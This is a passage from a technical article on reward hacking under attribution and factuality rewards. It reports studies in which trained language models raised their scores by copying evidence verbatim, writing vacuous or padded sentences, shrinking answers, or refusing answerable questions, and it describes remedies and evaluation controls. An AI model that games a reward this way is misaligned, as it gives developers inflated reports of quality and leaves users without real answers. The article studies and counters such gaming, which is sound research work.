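where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes every word of the first answer more likely and every word of the last one less likely. Each word gets its answer's advantage, whatever that word contributed, so training reinforces a useless sentence in the first answer and discourages a good sentence in the last.

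Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved. It slows down bad changes and good ones alike. In theory, training with this penalty ends at a model that gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / β),

where π₀(*y*) is the answer's probability under the original model. With β at GRPO's default of 0.04, an answer that scores 1 gains a factor of exp(0.25 / 0.04), or about 500, over an answer that scores 0.75. A short training run stops well before that point, but it moves in the same direction.

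### Attribution rewards in earlier dialogue work

By 2023, researchers were training dialogue models on attribution rewards with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. In *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models on two sets of conversations, including *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Their reward combined an entailment classifier's score with a KL term. Like most attribution metrics, the classifier doesn't take the conversation into account. They also tuned some of their evaluation metrics on the same three datasets as the classifier, including BEGIN, so a rise in those metrics would be weak evidence of improvement. Their human ratings and Q² scores are more independent of the reward.

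*Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations* (2023) had already reported copying in the same year. It describes a T5 model trained on FaithDial with a reward that added two scores, BLEU against the human reply and BERTScore against the evidence. Word overlap with the evidence rose from 75.5 to 94.7, while BLEU fell from 13.7 to 12.8. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to copy the evidence. In one conversation, when a user who hoped to become an accountant asked to know more about accounting, the model returned the whole evidence sentence without the word "which", making the reply ungrammatical.

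The researchers compared systems by adding up four metrics, and the new model won by 243.2 to 223.9. Word overlap with the evidence accounts for 19.2 points of the 19.3-point lead, because the small changes in the other three metrics nearly cancel out.

The same method worked better on MultiDoc2Dial, where the evidence is longer and the reply should use only part of it. BLEU rose from 25.4 to 31.2, and word overlap with the evidence hardly changed.

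The researchers also tried a classifier that could tell human replies from the model's own with 96% accuracy on FaithDial, but using it as a reward produced the worst results of any system they compared on that dataset.

### Why copying raises the reward

The most detailed evidence on attribution rewards comes from Pham and colleagues (October 2026). They trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker accepted. They counted a sentence as copied rather than authored if at least half of its words were in word-for-word matches of five or more words.

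Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of authored ones. The reward is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of sentence is:

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a).

If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, the reward rises with every sentence the model copies instead of writing. Suppose authored sentences pass 80% of the time and copied ones 96%. When 30% of the sentences are copied, the reward is 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.848. When 70% are copied, it is 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.912, although the authored sentences are no more reliable. To reach 0.912 without copying more, the model would have to raise the pass rate of its authored sentences from 80% to 89%, cutting their failures by almost half.

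These invented figures are close to real ones. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker accepted 84.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 95.8% of its copied ones before training. On ELI5, where a good answer needs more writing and less quoting, the figures were 76.1% and 97.0%.

Human readers found the same gap, so it is not simply due to bias in the checker. In RAGTruth, a collection of 131,087 labelled sentences, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The reward correctly scores copied sentences as better supported, but it doesn't measure whether the model can support what it writes itself.

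The checker also accepts authored sentences more often when they are closer to the source. Pham and colleagues sorted these sentences by similarity to the nearest passage sentence, and the checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third. A stricter definition of copying would therefore not remove the incentive. The incentive also does not depend on training. When the team picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from the untrained models, the copy share rose for every model and dataset they tested.

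### What two models learned from it

A model can raise the reward in the equation by copying, but it could also learn to write better-supported sentences. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways to see which would happen. The table gives their results on ASQA, as percentages except for length. "Vacuous" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts when given only the question as evidence, and "exact match" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

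| Training | Reward | Exact match | Length in words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
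| Preference pairs, equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum and made the answers much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them contained no authored sentence, compared with 15% before training, even though the prompt told the model to answer in its own words. Most of the shortening happened in the first quarter of training, so a developer who planned to stop early would have had little time to notice.

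Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut from the same reward. After training, its answers averaged fewer than eight words, and exact match had fallen from 35.2 to 0.5. But its reward had risen from 87.3 to 99.8 and its copy share had fallen from 45.5 to 4.6, so a developer who watched only those two numbers would have thought the training a great success. The model's most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The passages do support such sentences, so adding another checker doesn't expose the failure. A second checker, not used in training, accepted 99.8% of the model's authored sentences.

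The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for copying:

reward = *R* − λ × copy share.

They set λ to the gap in support between copied and authored sentences, 0.071 for this model, so that copying would no longer give an advantage. The model then declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. A refusal copies nothing and is often a single sentence, so the answer gets the maximum score if the checker accepts that sentence.

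The KL result is less damaging than it looks, because refusing is sometimes correct. A language-model judge examined refusals from all four models and five datasets, and found that the passages didn't contain the answer in 79% of refusals by models trained with the KL penalty. The copy penalty did harm, because 47% of the refusals it produced were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

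Pham and colleagues tried only one non-zero strength, β, for the KL penalty. They argue from the theoretical formula that a larger β would shrink the gain and the shortcut together. This is plausible but untested, and a milder change might still have been an acceptable compromise.

The last two rows of the table show results from direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of scoring new ones during training. The model learned to prefer the answer with the higher reward in each pair. Copying increased even when the two answers in every pair contained almost the same amount of copied text, probably because the preferred answer tended to be closer to the passages in ways the matching did not measure.

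### Rewarding only authored sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives one advantage to a whole answer. Pham and colleagues applied it to their samples from the untrained models and counted which sentences it would make more likely. Among the sentences whose probability would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones, and 75.5% of the grounded ones (authored sentences that are supported and not vacuous), but only 20.7% of the unsupported authored ones. GRPO can therefore discourage invention, but it barely distinguishes grounded sentences from copied ones.

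Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. To earn any credit, a sentence must pass three tests:

- it is not copied;
- it is not vacuous;
- the checker gives it a probability *p* above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

A sentence that passes all three earns

credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5.

This is 0 at *p* = 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. A sentence with *p* just above 0.5 therefore gets much less credit than one with *p* = 1. The program then calculates the advantage as before, but from the credits of all the sentences in the group instead of the rewards of whole answers.

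Suppose the model writes two answers to a question. The first has two grounded sentences and a copied one, all supported. The second has two grounded sentences and an unsupported one. Their rewards under GRPO are 1 and 2/3. The table shows the advantages if every grounded sentence earns a credit of 1.

| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, first answer | +1 | +0.71 |
| Copied, first answer | +1 | −1.41 |
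| Grounded, second answer | −1 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported, second answer | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence. It also discourages two good sentences because they are in the same answer as a bad one. ASC gives all four grounded sentences the same advantage. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's GRPO reward to 1, so writing less is a quick way to increase the reward. Under ASC, shortening an answer doesn't increase the credit of the remaining sentences.

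Pham and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. The next table gives averages across all five for Qwen3.5-9B. The error rate is the share of authored sentences that the passages don't support, as judged by a separate language model. The "sentence reward" also scores each sentence separately, but without the tests for copying and vacuity.

| Training | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
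|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty gave the lowest error rate by far, but only because the model refused four questions in five. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC cut the authored error rate by 38% at the median and raised the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20, so the error rate didn't fall only because the model wrote more.

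ASC's advantage over the simpler sentence reward is less clear. On three of the four models, the sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC. Pham and colleagues exclude many of the sentence reward's results from the ranking because the copy share rose by more than three points. If that limit is raised to ten points, ASC has the lowest error rate in only 8 of the 20 combinations. ASC's lead in supported authored sentences does not depend on the limit, so whether to choose it over the sentence reward depends mainly on how much a developer wants the model to write in its own words.

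Two human annotators checked the gain in reliability without using an automatic score. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after, without knowing which was which. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a difference that would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. This is the strongest evidence that ASC improved the writing as well as the score.

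There is less evidence that readers would prefer the new answers. In 75 pairs of whole answers, the annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and the rest were ties. If ties are excluded, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Two language-model judges compared far more pairs and rated ASC about level with the original model, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. They preferred ASC to GRPO with the KL penalty in about 56% of cases.

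The copy test compares words, so a model can pass it by closely rewording the source. One passage describes Linux as "very much like UNIX", and the model trained with ASC called it "very similar to UNIX". Such sentences count as authored, although they take little understanding to write. Pham and colleagues found that after training, sentences just below the copying threshold fell from 11.3% to 9.2% of authored sentences, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. Close rewording is common, but training with ASC doesn't seem to have increased it.

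Refusals are a more serious limitation. ASC generally gives no credit for a refusal, so the trained model attempts most of the questions that the original model rightly declined. On 181 such questions, the judge preferred the trained model's answer only 32.3% of the time, counting ties as half. A dialogue system often receives evidence that doesn't answer the user's question, so its developer would need a separate reward for correct refusals. ASC is also unsuitable for products that should quote their sources exactly.

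The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, and each competing method had a single training run.

### Rewards for true claims

Some related work rewards models for claims that a web search confirms, whether or not the model was given a source. This measures truth more than attribution, but it uses the same kind of precision score and has similar problems. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a variant of GRPO. It used VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and checks each one against search results.

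Chen and colleagues warn that a model can game such a score by giving fewer details or by giving correct facts about something else. In an early run, they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then filled the rest of the answer with correct statements about immigration law.

Their full reward for a properly formatted response is

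*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ *w*.

*T* is the number of claims and *F* is the number that the search supports. The first term is therefore roughly precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third term, *w* is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. A stronger judge, GPT-4o, compared each response with the original model's to determine the win rate.

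| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

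Adding the detail term to precision improved both factual measures but produced the least popular responses in the table. Chen and colleagues found that the model had padded them with true but irrelevant general statements. A developer who relied on precision and the number of supported facts would have picked the wrong version. Adding relevance to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose that version, which has no separate term for detail, as their main model.

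The table does not show the brevity that Chen and colleagues warn about. When the model was trained on precision alone, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The "+ 1" in the first term may explain this, because a response with one correct claim scores only 1/2, while one with fifty correct claims scores 50/51. A small change to the formula can therefore remove much of the incentive to say very little.

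The win rate deserves some caution because the relevance term rewards almost the same thing that the win rate measures. The training judge was a weaker model than GPT-4o, but both judges compared the response with the original model's. No people rated the responses.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five methods for improving factual accuracy, including that of Chen and colleagues, on the same version of Llama-3.1-8B. They evaluated them with the same tests and found no clear improvement over the original model. Only two gains were significant. One was a small gain for Chen and colleagues' method after irrelevant claims had been removed, and it disappeared under a slightly different scoring choice. The other was an artefact of very short answers.

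Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth as many as Chen and colleagues ran, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The reward hardly rose. Their result shows that a small amount of training achieves little, but it doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' full method fails.

Their analysis of the scores is more informative. The table gives three of their results for short biographies. F1 combines precision with a measure of how many supported facts the response contains.

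| Model | Claims per response | Precision | Precision without irrelevant claims | F1 without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

FAITH, one of the five methods, has the highest precision because its biographies are usually a single word or short phrase. Their average length fell from 274 words to 3. The answers were already that short after an earlier stage of training on brief quiz answers, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. On general instructions, the same model had a precision of only 0.101 because the evaluators gave zero to any response without a claim. Leaving out those responses would have raised it to 0.781. To interpret such a table, a reader needs to know first how many claims the responses made, then how the evaluators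 scored responses that made none.

For every model that wrote at length, irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. The original model lost about as much as the trained ones, so most of the padding was there before training. But padding still raised the reward. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with Chen and colleagues' method but without the relevance term generated a statement that it didn't know him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, so it could not have offset that score, and a second run that included the term gave much the same results.

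These losses are probably overestimates. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and two people who checked a sample agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim.

Another of the five methods shows how refusals can inflate a score. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points for answering, so it maximises its expected score by declining whenever *p* is below 2/3. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time; the exception was the run that followed the published recipe most closely. KnowRL's developers reported that the model they released had become more accurate on a set of hard questions. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 of them and also found a rise, from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this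 measure excludes refusals. The model declined 93% of the questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Larger models and real conversations

Larger models also seem to be affected by these incentives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They report that rewards based on FActScore, another claim-by-claim precision measure, consistently improved precision but reduced recall. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so this is only modest evidence about those systems.

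Their remedy rewards recall without asking people to list the relevant facts. They had the original model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important claims that Wikipedia supported. During training, the model got a higher reward for covering the checklist correctly and a lower one for making claims that a second model judged likely to be false. They found that this gave the best balance of precision and recall. The checklist contains only facts that the original model could already produce, so it can't reveal gaps in what the model knows.

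Rewarding only recall fails in the opposite way. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a reward for covering a list of desired points. The responses became longer and less accurate, and a judge preferred them to the original model's only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each sentence to be necessary and correct, coverage stayed about the same and the win rate rose to 68.0%.

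Several of these remedies would work differently in dialogue. Many replies are one sentence long, and if every answer has just one sentence, ASC's sentence-level comparison becomes ordinary GRPO and only its three tests still make a difference. The test for vacuous sentences would also need the whole conversation in place of the question. Otherwise, a sentence that repeats what the system said two turns earlier could earn full credit if it didn't match the passage's wording.

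ASC would also teach the model to stop writing friendly remarks and follow-up questions. No passage supports "That sounds like fun" or "Have you been there before?", so ASC would treat them like invented facts. A developer could give such sentences an advantage of zero, as ASC already does for the spaces between sentences. Training would then neither encourage nor discourage them directly, and the reward would apply only to sentences that state something about the evidence.

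## Checking what else changed, and combining the scores

An attribution score can rise because a system supports its claims better, or because it copies more, says less or declines more questions. A developer can usually tell which by running a few other checks, most of which only involve counting words, on the same replies before and after the change.

### Measures to run beside the score

Suppose a user asks, "How long does an octopus live?" The evidence, from the earlier example, is "The common octopus typically lives for one to two years, and the female dies soon after her eggs hatch." The original system replies, "Only a year or two, I'm afraid, if it's a common octopus." After optimisation, it replies, "An octopus lives for some time. The common octopus lives for one to two years." A checker would probably accept both sentences of the new reply.

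In the formulas below, *n* is the number of words in the reply, and ℓ is the length of each span that the reply shares word for word with the evidence. The new reply has four such spans: "octopus" (1 word), "lives for" (2), "the common octopus" (3) and "lives for one to two years" (6).

| Measure | Formula | Original reply | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | *n* | 12 | 15 |
| Copy share | words in matches of five or more / *n* | 0/12 = 0 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
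| Longest common subsequence | LCS / *n* | 2/12 = 0.17 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Coverage | sum of ℓ / *n* | 3/12 = 0.25 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| Density | sum of ℓ² / *n* | 5/12 = 0.42 | 50/15 = 3.33 |
| Vacuous share | vacuous sentences / supported authored sentences | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Refusal rate | refusals / replies | 0 | 0 |
| Fit to the last turn | see below | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it is "the common octopus lives for one to two years", which skips "typically". Density is sensitive to long spans because it squares their lengths, so in this example it rises eightfold while coverage triples.

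The vacuous share is 1 because the question already implies the new reply's only authored sentence, "An octopus lives for some time". The other sentence counts as copied because six of its nine words are in one long match.

Fit is the reply's average log-probability per word after the user's real message, minus the same average after an unrelated message. With invented values, the original reply scores −2.4 − (−3.6) = 1.2 and the new one scores −2.1 − (−2.9) = 0.8. The new reply is more likely than the original after the real message, but its fit is lower because it is also fairly likely after other messages. Subtracting the average for the unrelated message removes much of the advantage that bland text has under a plain likelihood score.

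Each measure reveals a different kind of gaming, and a system could game each of them in turn.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Replies cut down to one safe claim, or swollen with source text | Replacing useful content with filler |
| Copy share | Long verbatim passages | Changing one word in every five |
| Longest common subsequence | Copies with a few words deleted or inserted | Putting the clauses in a different order |
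| Coverage | Heavy reuse of the source's words in any order | Swapping in synonyms |
| Density | Long copied spans, as opposed to scattered shared words | Breaking up the spans, or adding an unrelated sentence |
| Vacuous share | Sentences that only restate the question | Adding one trivial detail from the source |
| Refusal rate | Declining hard questions | Giving a vague answer instead |
| Fit to the last turn | Replies that ignore the user | Repeating the user's own words |

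These measures therefore work better as checks than as further targets. For example, when Pham and colleagues added a copying penalty to their reward, the model learned to refuse instead. Some copying is also unavoidable. A reply about octopuses has to use the word "octopus", so a coverage of zero would be a bad sign.

Any score that leaves out refusals should be reported with the refusal rate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. GPT-5 mini was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted, and Claude 4.1 Opus on 47.4%. But GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and Claude 4.1 Opus declined 29.9%, so they answered 16.0% and 33.2% of all questions correctly. When a model is given evidence, the developer should also count separately the refusals where the evidence contained the answer, since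 refusing may be correct when it didn't.

Averages can hide differences between replies. If half of a system's replies are verbatim copies and the rest are in its own words, its average copy share is the same as that of a system that copies half of every reply. It helps to calculate the change for each reply and read the twenty or so that changed most.

### Comparison at equal copying

If both attribution and copying have risen, the developer still needs to know how much of the rise in attribution the extra copying explains. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, answered this question for summarisation by building controls that copied more but were not designed to be more accurate.

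They sorted the training examples by the coverage of the human-written summary and divided them into quarters. They then trained BART, a language model of the time with 406 million parameters, on each quarter separately. The model trained on the most extractive quarter learned to copy most, and the one trained on the least extractive quarter learned to copy least. For 200 articles, three annotators judged whether the source supported each summary. On Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, the four controls gave this curve:

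| Control | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Copying more was therefore enough to raise human judgements of faithfulness by 17 points. A new method gets credit only for how far it lies above this curve.

Ladhak and colleagues placed two published methods on it. Loss Truncation drops training examples that are very hard for the model to predict, because many of these contain unsupported claims. The other method trains only on the words that an error detector called DAE labels as factual. The control figures in the next table come from straight lines drawn between the four points above.

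| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector by Ladhak and colleagues | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Compared with ordinary training, Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points and DAE gained 3.0. Neither did better than a control that copied as much, so the published gains could have come from copying alone. The small negative differences from the control don't show that the methods did harm, because with 200 articles each figure has a margin of error of at least three points.

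On a second dataset, WikiHow, DAE did lie above the curve, and Loss Truncation again lay below it. The published tables give conflicting coverage and faithfulness figures for the WikiHow systems, so the exact distances from the curve are uncertain. The WikiHow controls also differ in more than copying, since the human summaries in the most extractive quarter average 5.5 words, compared with 7.6 in the least extractive quarter.

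The selector beats the curve by taking one summary from each of the four controls and picking the least extractive one that a trained checker accepts. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements instead of the checker, 98% of the Gigaword summaries were faithful at a coverage of only 63.6%. The controls could therefore often write a faithful summary in new words, but it was difficult to recognise.

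The same reasoning applies to a dialogue system. Suppose its attribution score rises from .85 to .92 while its copy share rises from .30 to .50. As controls, the team builds two versions of the old system that copy more. One has a copy share of .40 and scores .89, and the other has a copy share of .60 and scores .97. Interpolating between them, a control with a copy share of .50 would score about .93. At equal copying, the new system therefore scores about .01 lower than the old one, even though its raw score rose by .07. If the control had scored .88 instead, .04 of that rise would have been a real gain.

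A team that can't train four models could instruct the old system to quote its source more and more closely, and score the results. This control takes less compute but isolates copying less well, because the instruction may also change length and tone. The comparison also depends on which measure of copying the team holds equal. A system that matches the control on copy share may still paraphrase the source more closely, so the comparison is worth repeating with coverage or the longest common subsequence.

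### What a copy of the source would score

A related control from 2026 applies to scores that count how many expected answers appear in a reply. Developers often report such scores to show that a gain in attribution didn't cost any content. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, points out that the text supplied to the model may already contain those answers. For each question, the copy ceiling is

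*c* = expected answers that appear in the supplied text / expected answers.

The gain over copy is the recall of the real answer minus the recall that a system would get by returning the supplied text unchanged.

O'Hare tested ten models on 510 questions generated from a database of concepts. The models named 26.5% of the expected concepts on average without supplied text, and about 92% with it. A verbatim copy of the text would have scored even higher, at 96.4%, and every model fell between 2.2 and 6.7 points below that. Across 11,360 pairs of a model and an expected name, the model supplied a name missing from the text only three times.

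The result doesn't measure attribution or show that the models merely copied. If an answer requires two steps of reasoning but the final name is somewhere in the text, a reasoned answer and a copied one get the same recall. The "ceiling" isn't a real limit either, since a model could add correct names from memory. In a separate test on 114 questions, a language-model judge rated answers 0.27 points higher on a five-point scale when the system supplied text, so the text seems to have helped, even though copying it would have scored higher on recall. O'Hare evaluated his own system without human raters, so the method is more useful to others than the exact numbers.

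An older benchmark shows how much the subtraction can matter for ordinary question answering. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, which tests whether a model can answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. On the ASQA questions, the ChatGPT of the time received five passages, and its answers contained 40.4% of the expected short answers. The passages contained 56.8%, so the gain over copy was −16.4 points. Returning only the first passage would have scored 35.1%. A steady recall score during optimisation is therefore weak evidence that the answers are still good, because a system that had started pasting in passages could get the same score.

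Subtracting the copy baseline from an attribution score is less informative because the baseline is close to 1 for any question. Controls with different amounts of copying are a better comparison for attribution scores.

### Keeping one metric out of the optimisation

A metric used to select replies will overstate the improvement, because picking the highest-scoring replies also picks some whose scores are too high. ALCE provides a direct measurement of this for attribution. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, which is the share of sentences that an entailment model classifies as fully supported by their citations. People then judged citation recall for 100 questions from each of two datasets.

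| Dataset | Automatic score, before and after selection | Human judgement, before and after selection |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 75.3 → 83.9 | 74.7 → 79.3 |
| ELI5 | 52.8 → 63.0 | 50.8 → 59.7 |

Before selection, the automatic score was within two points of the human score on both datasets. After selection, it was 4.6 points too high on ASQA and 3.3 on ELI5. Selection improved the answers, but on ASQA the automatic score rose almost twice as much as the human score. There were only four candidates, and a search through fifty would give the metric's errors more chances to affect which answer is selected.

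The usual remedy is to report a held-out metric, but this helps less if that metric shares the selection metric's errors. Suppose an optimised score rises by .10, of which .02 comes from better support, .05 from a bias towards copying and .03 from errors specific to that metric. The score on a second metric with the same bias would rise by .07, which excludes the .03 but is still more than three times the real improvement.

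Translation researchers have tested this more thoroughly than dialogue researchers have. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and used various metrics to pick one. They compared the result with greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most likely next word each time. They used professional-style error ratings on 400 text segments in each of six language pairs.

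Picking translations by a single metric generally brought no improvement that human raters could detect. For example, people rated the translations picked using MetricX-QE, a trained model that scores a translation without a reference, below the greedy translations. Six other trained metrics scored them higher than the greedy translations, so checking with any of the six would have seemed to confirm an improvement.

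In one case, a seller says in Chinese that an item hasn't been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. Optimising for either of two trained metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, led to a fluent translation that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. XCOMET-XXL gave this translation a perfect 1.000, so using one metric to check the other would not have exposed the mistake. Two other metrics scored it below the greedy translation.

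Earlier studies had found that people did prefer translations picked by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this selection made older systems' translations more fluent, whereas modern systems are already fluent and mainly lose accuracy from it. A single rater scored each translation, so the individual ratings are noisy.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. They used COMET, another trained metric, to choose among 20 translations from English into Chinese. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF, which compares sequences of characters with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing with BLEURT, a third trained metric, distorted COMET scores similarly but less strongly. COMET and BLEURT scores correlate at 0.75 across individual translations, probably because the two metrics have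 similar training data.

Prompted judges had the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET and chrF scores both fell. The effect was milder when they used a metric to choose training data instead of finished translations. Models trained on the chosen data still scored best on the metric used to choose it, but their scores on most other metrics also improved.

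When dissimilar metrics disagree about a gain, a person needs to check it. A fall in chrF alone does not prove harm, because character overlap is a crude guide to quality. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a sensible protocol in which KIWI22 is used only to select translations, five other metrics evaluate them, and people rate the results for one language pair. However, one of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as KIWI22. In the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, selecting with KIWI22 raised the XCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 84.0 while chrF fell from 57.2 to 51.9.

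Two entailment-based attribution checkers are likely to share a preference for copied sentences. A better held-out metric would differ from the optimised one in its inputs, for instance by including the conversation, and in its training. The hand-written replies used to test a metric before optimisation can help in choosing the held-out one. If both metrics rank the verbatim copy above a good paraphrase, neither can protect against the other's bias.

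Using several metrics for selection can improve the system. Kovacs and colleagues ranked candidate translations by each of several metrics and picked the one with the best average rank, and people rated these translations significantly better than the greedy ones. But the metrics used for selection are then no longer held out. A held-out metric also loses that status, more slowly, when a team uses it to choose among twenty versions of a system, so it makes sense to reserve one metric, or a fresh set of conversations, for the final comparison.

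### How combination rules can hide a loss

A team with several scores needs a rule for deciding whether the new system is better. In this invented comparison, the new system supports far more of its replies but answers the user less often.

| | Old system | New system | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that are supported | .80 | .98 | New |
| Share that answer the user | .80 | .68 | Old |
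| Plain average | .80 | .83 | New |
| Weighted sum (70% support, 30% answering) | .80 | .89 | New |
| Harmonic mean | .80 | .80 | New, by .003 |
| Minimum of .75 for answering | Pass | Fail | Old |
| Share of replies that are supported and answer the user | .72 | .67 | Old |

The new system scores higher on all three kinds of average, although it fails to answer almost a third of its users and does not meet the minimum threshold.

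A weighted sum lets a gain in one score offset a loss in another at a fixed ratio. With these weights, one extra point of support makes up for a loss of 2.3 points in answering. That is convenient if the team has a reason for the ratio, but most teams choose weights by intuition.

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score as the two scores move apart. For scores *a* and *s*, a small change in *s* counts (*a*/*s*)² times as much as the same change in *a*. When *a* is .98 and *s* is .68, it counts about 2.1 times as much. This discourages systems that do well on one score and poorly on the other, but doesn't rule them out.

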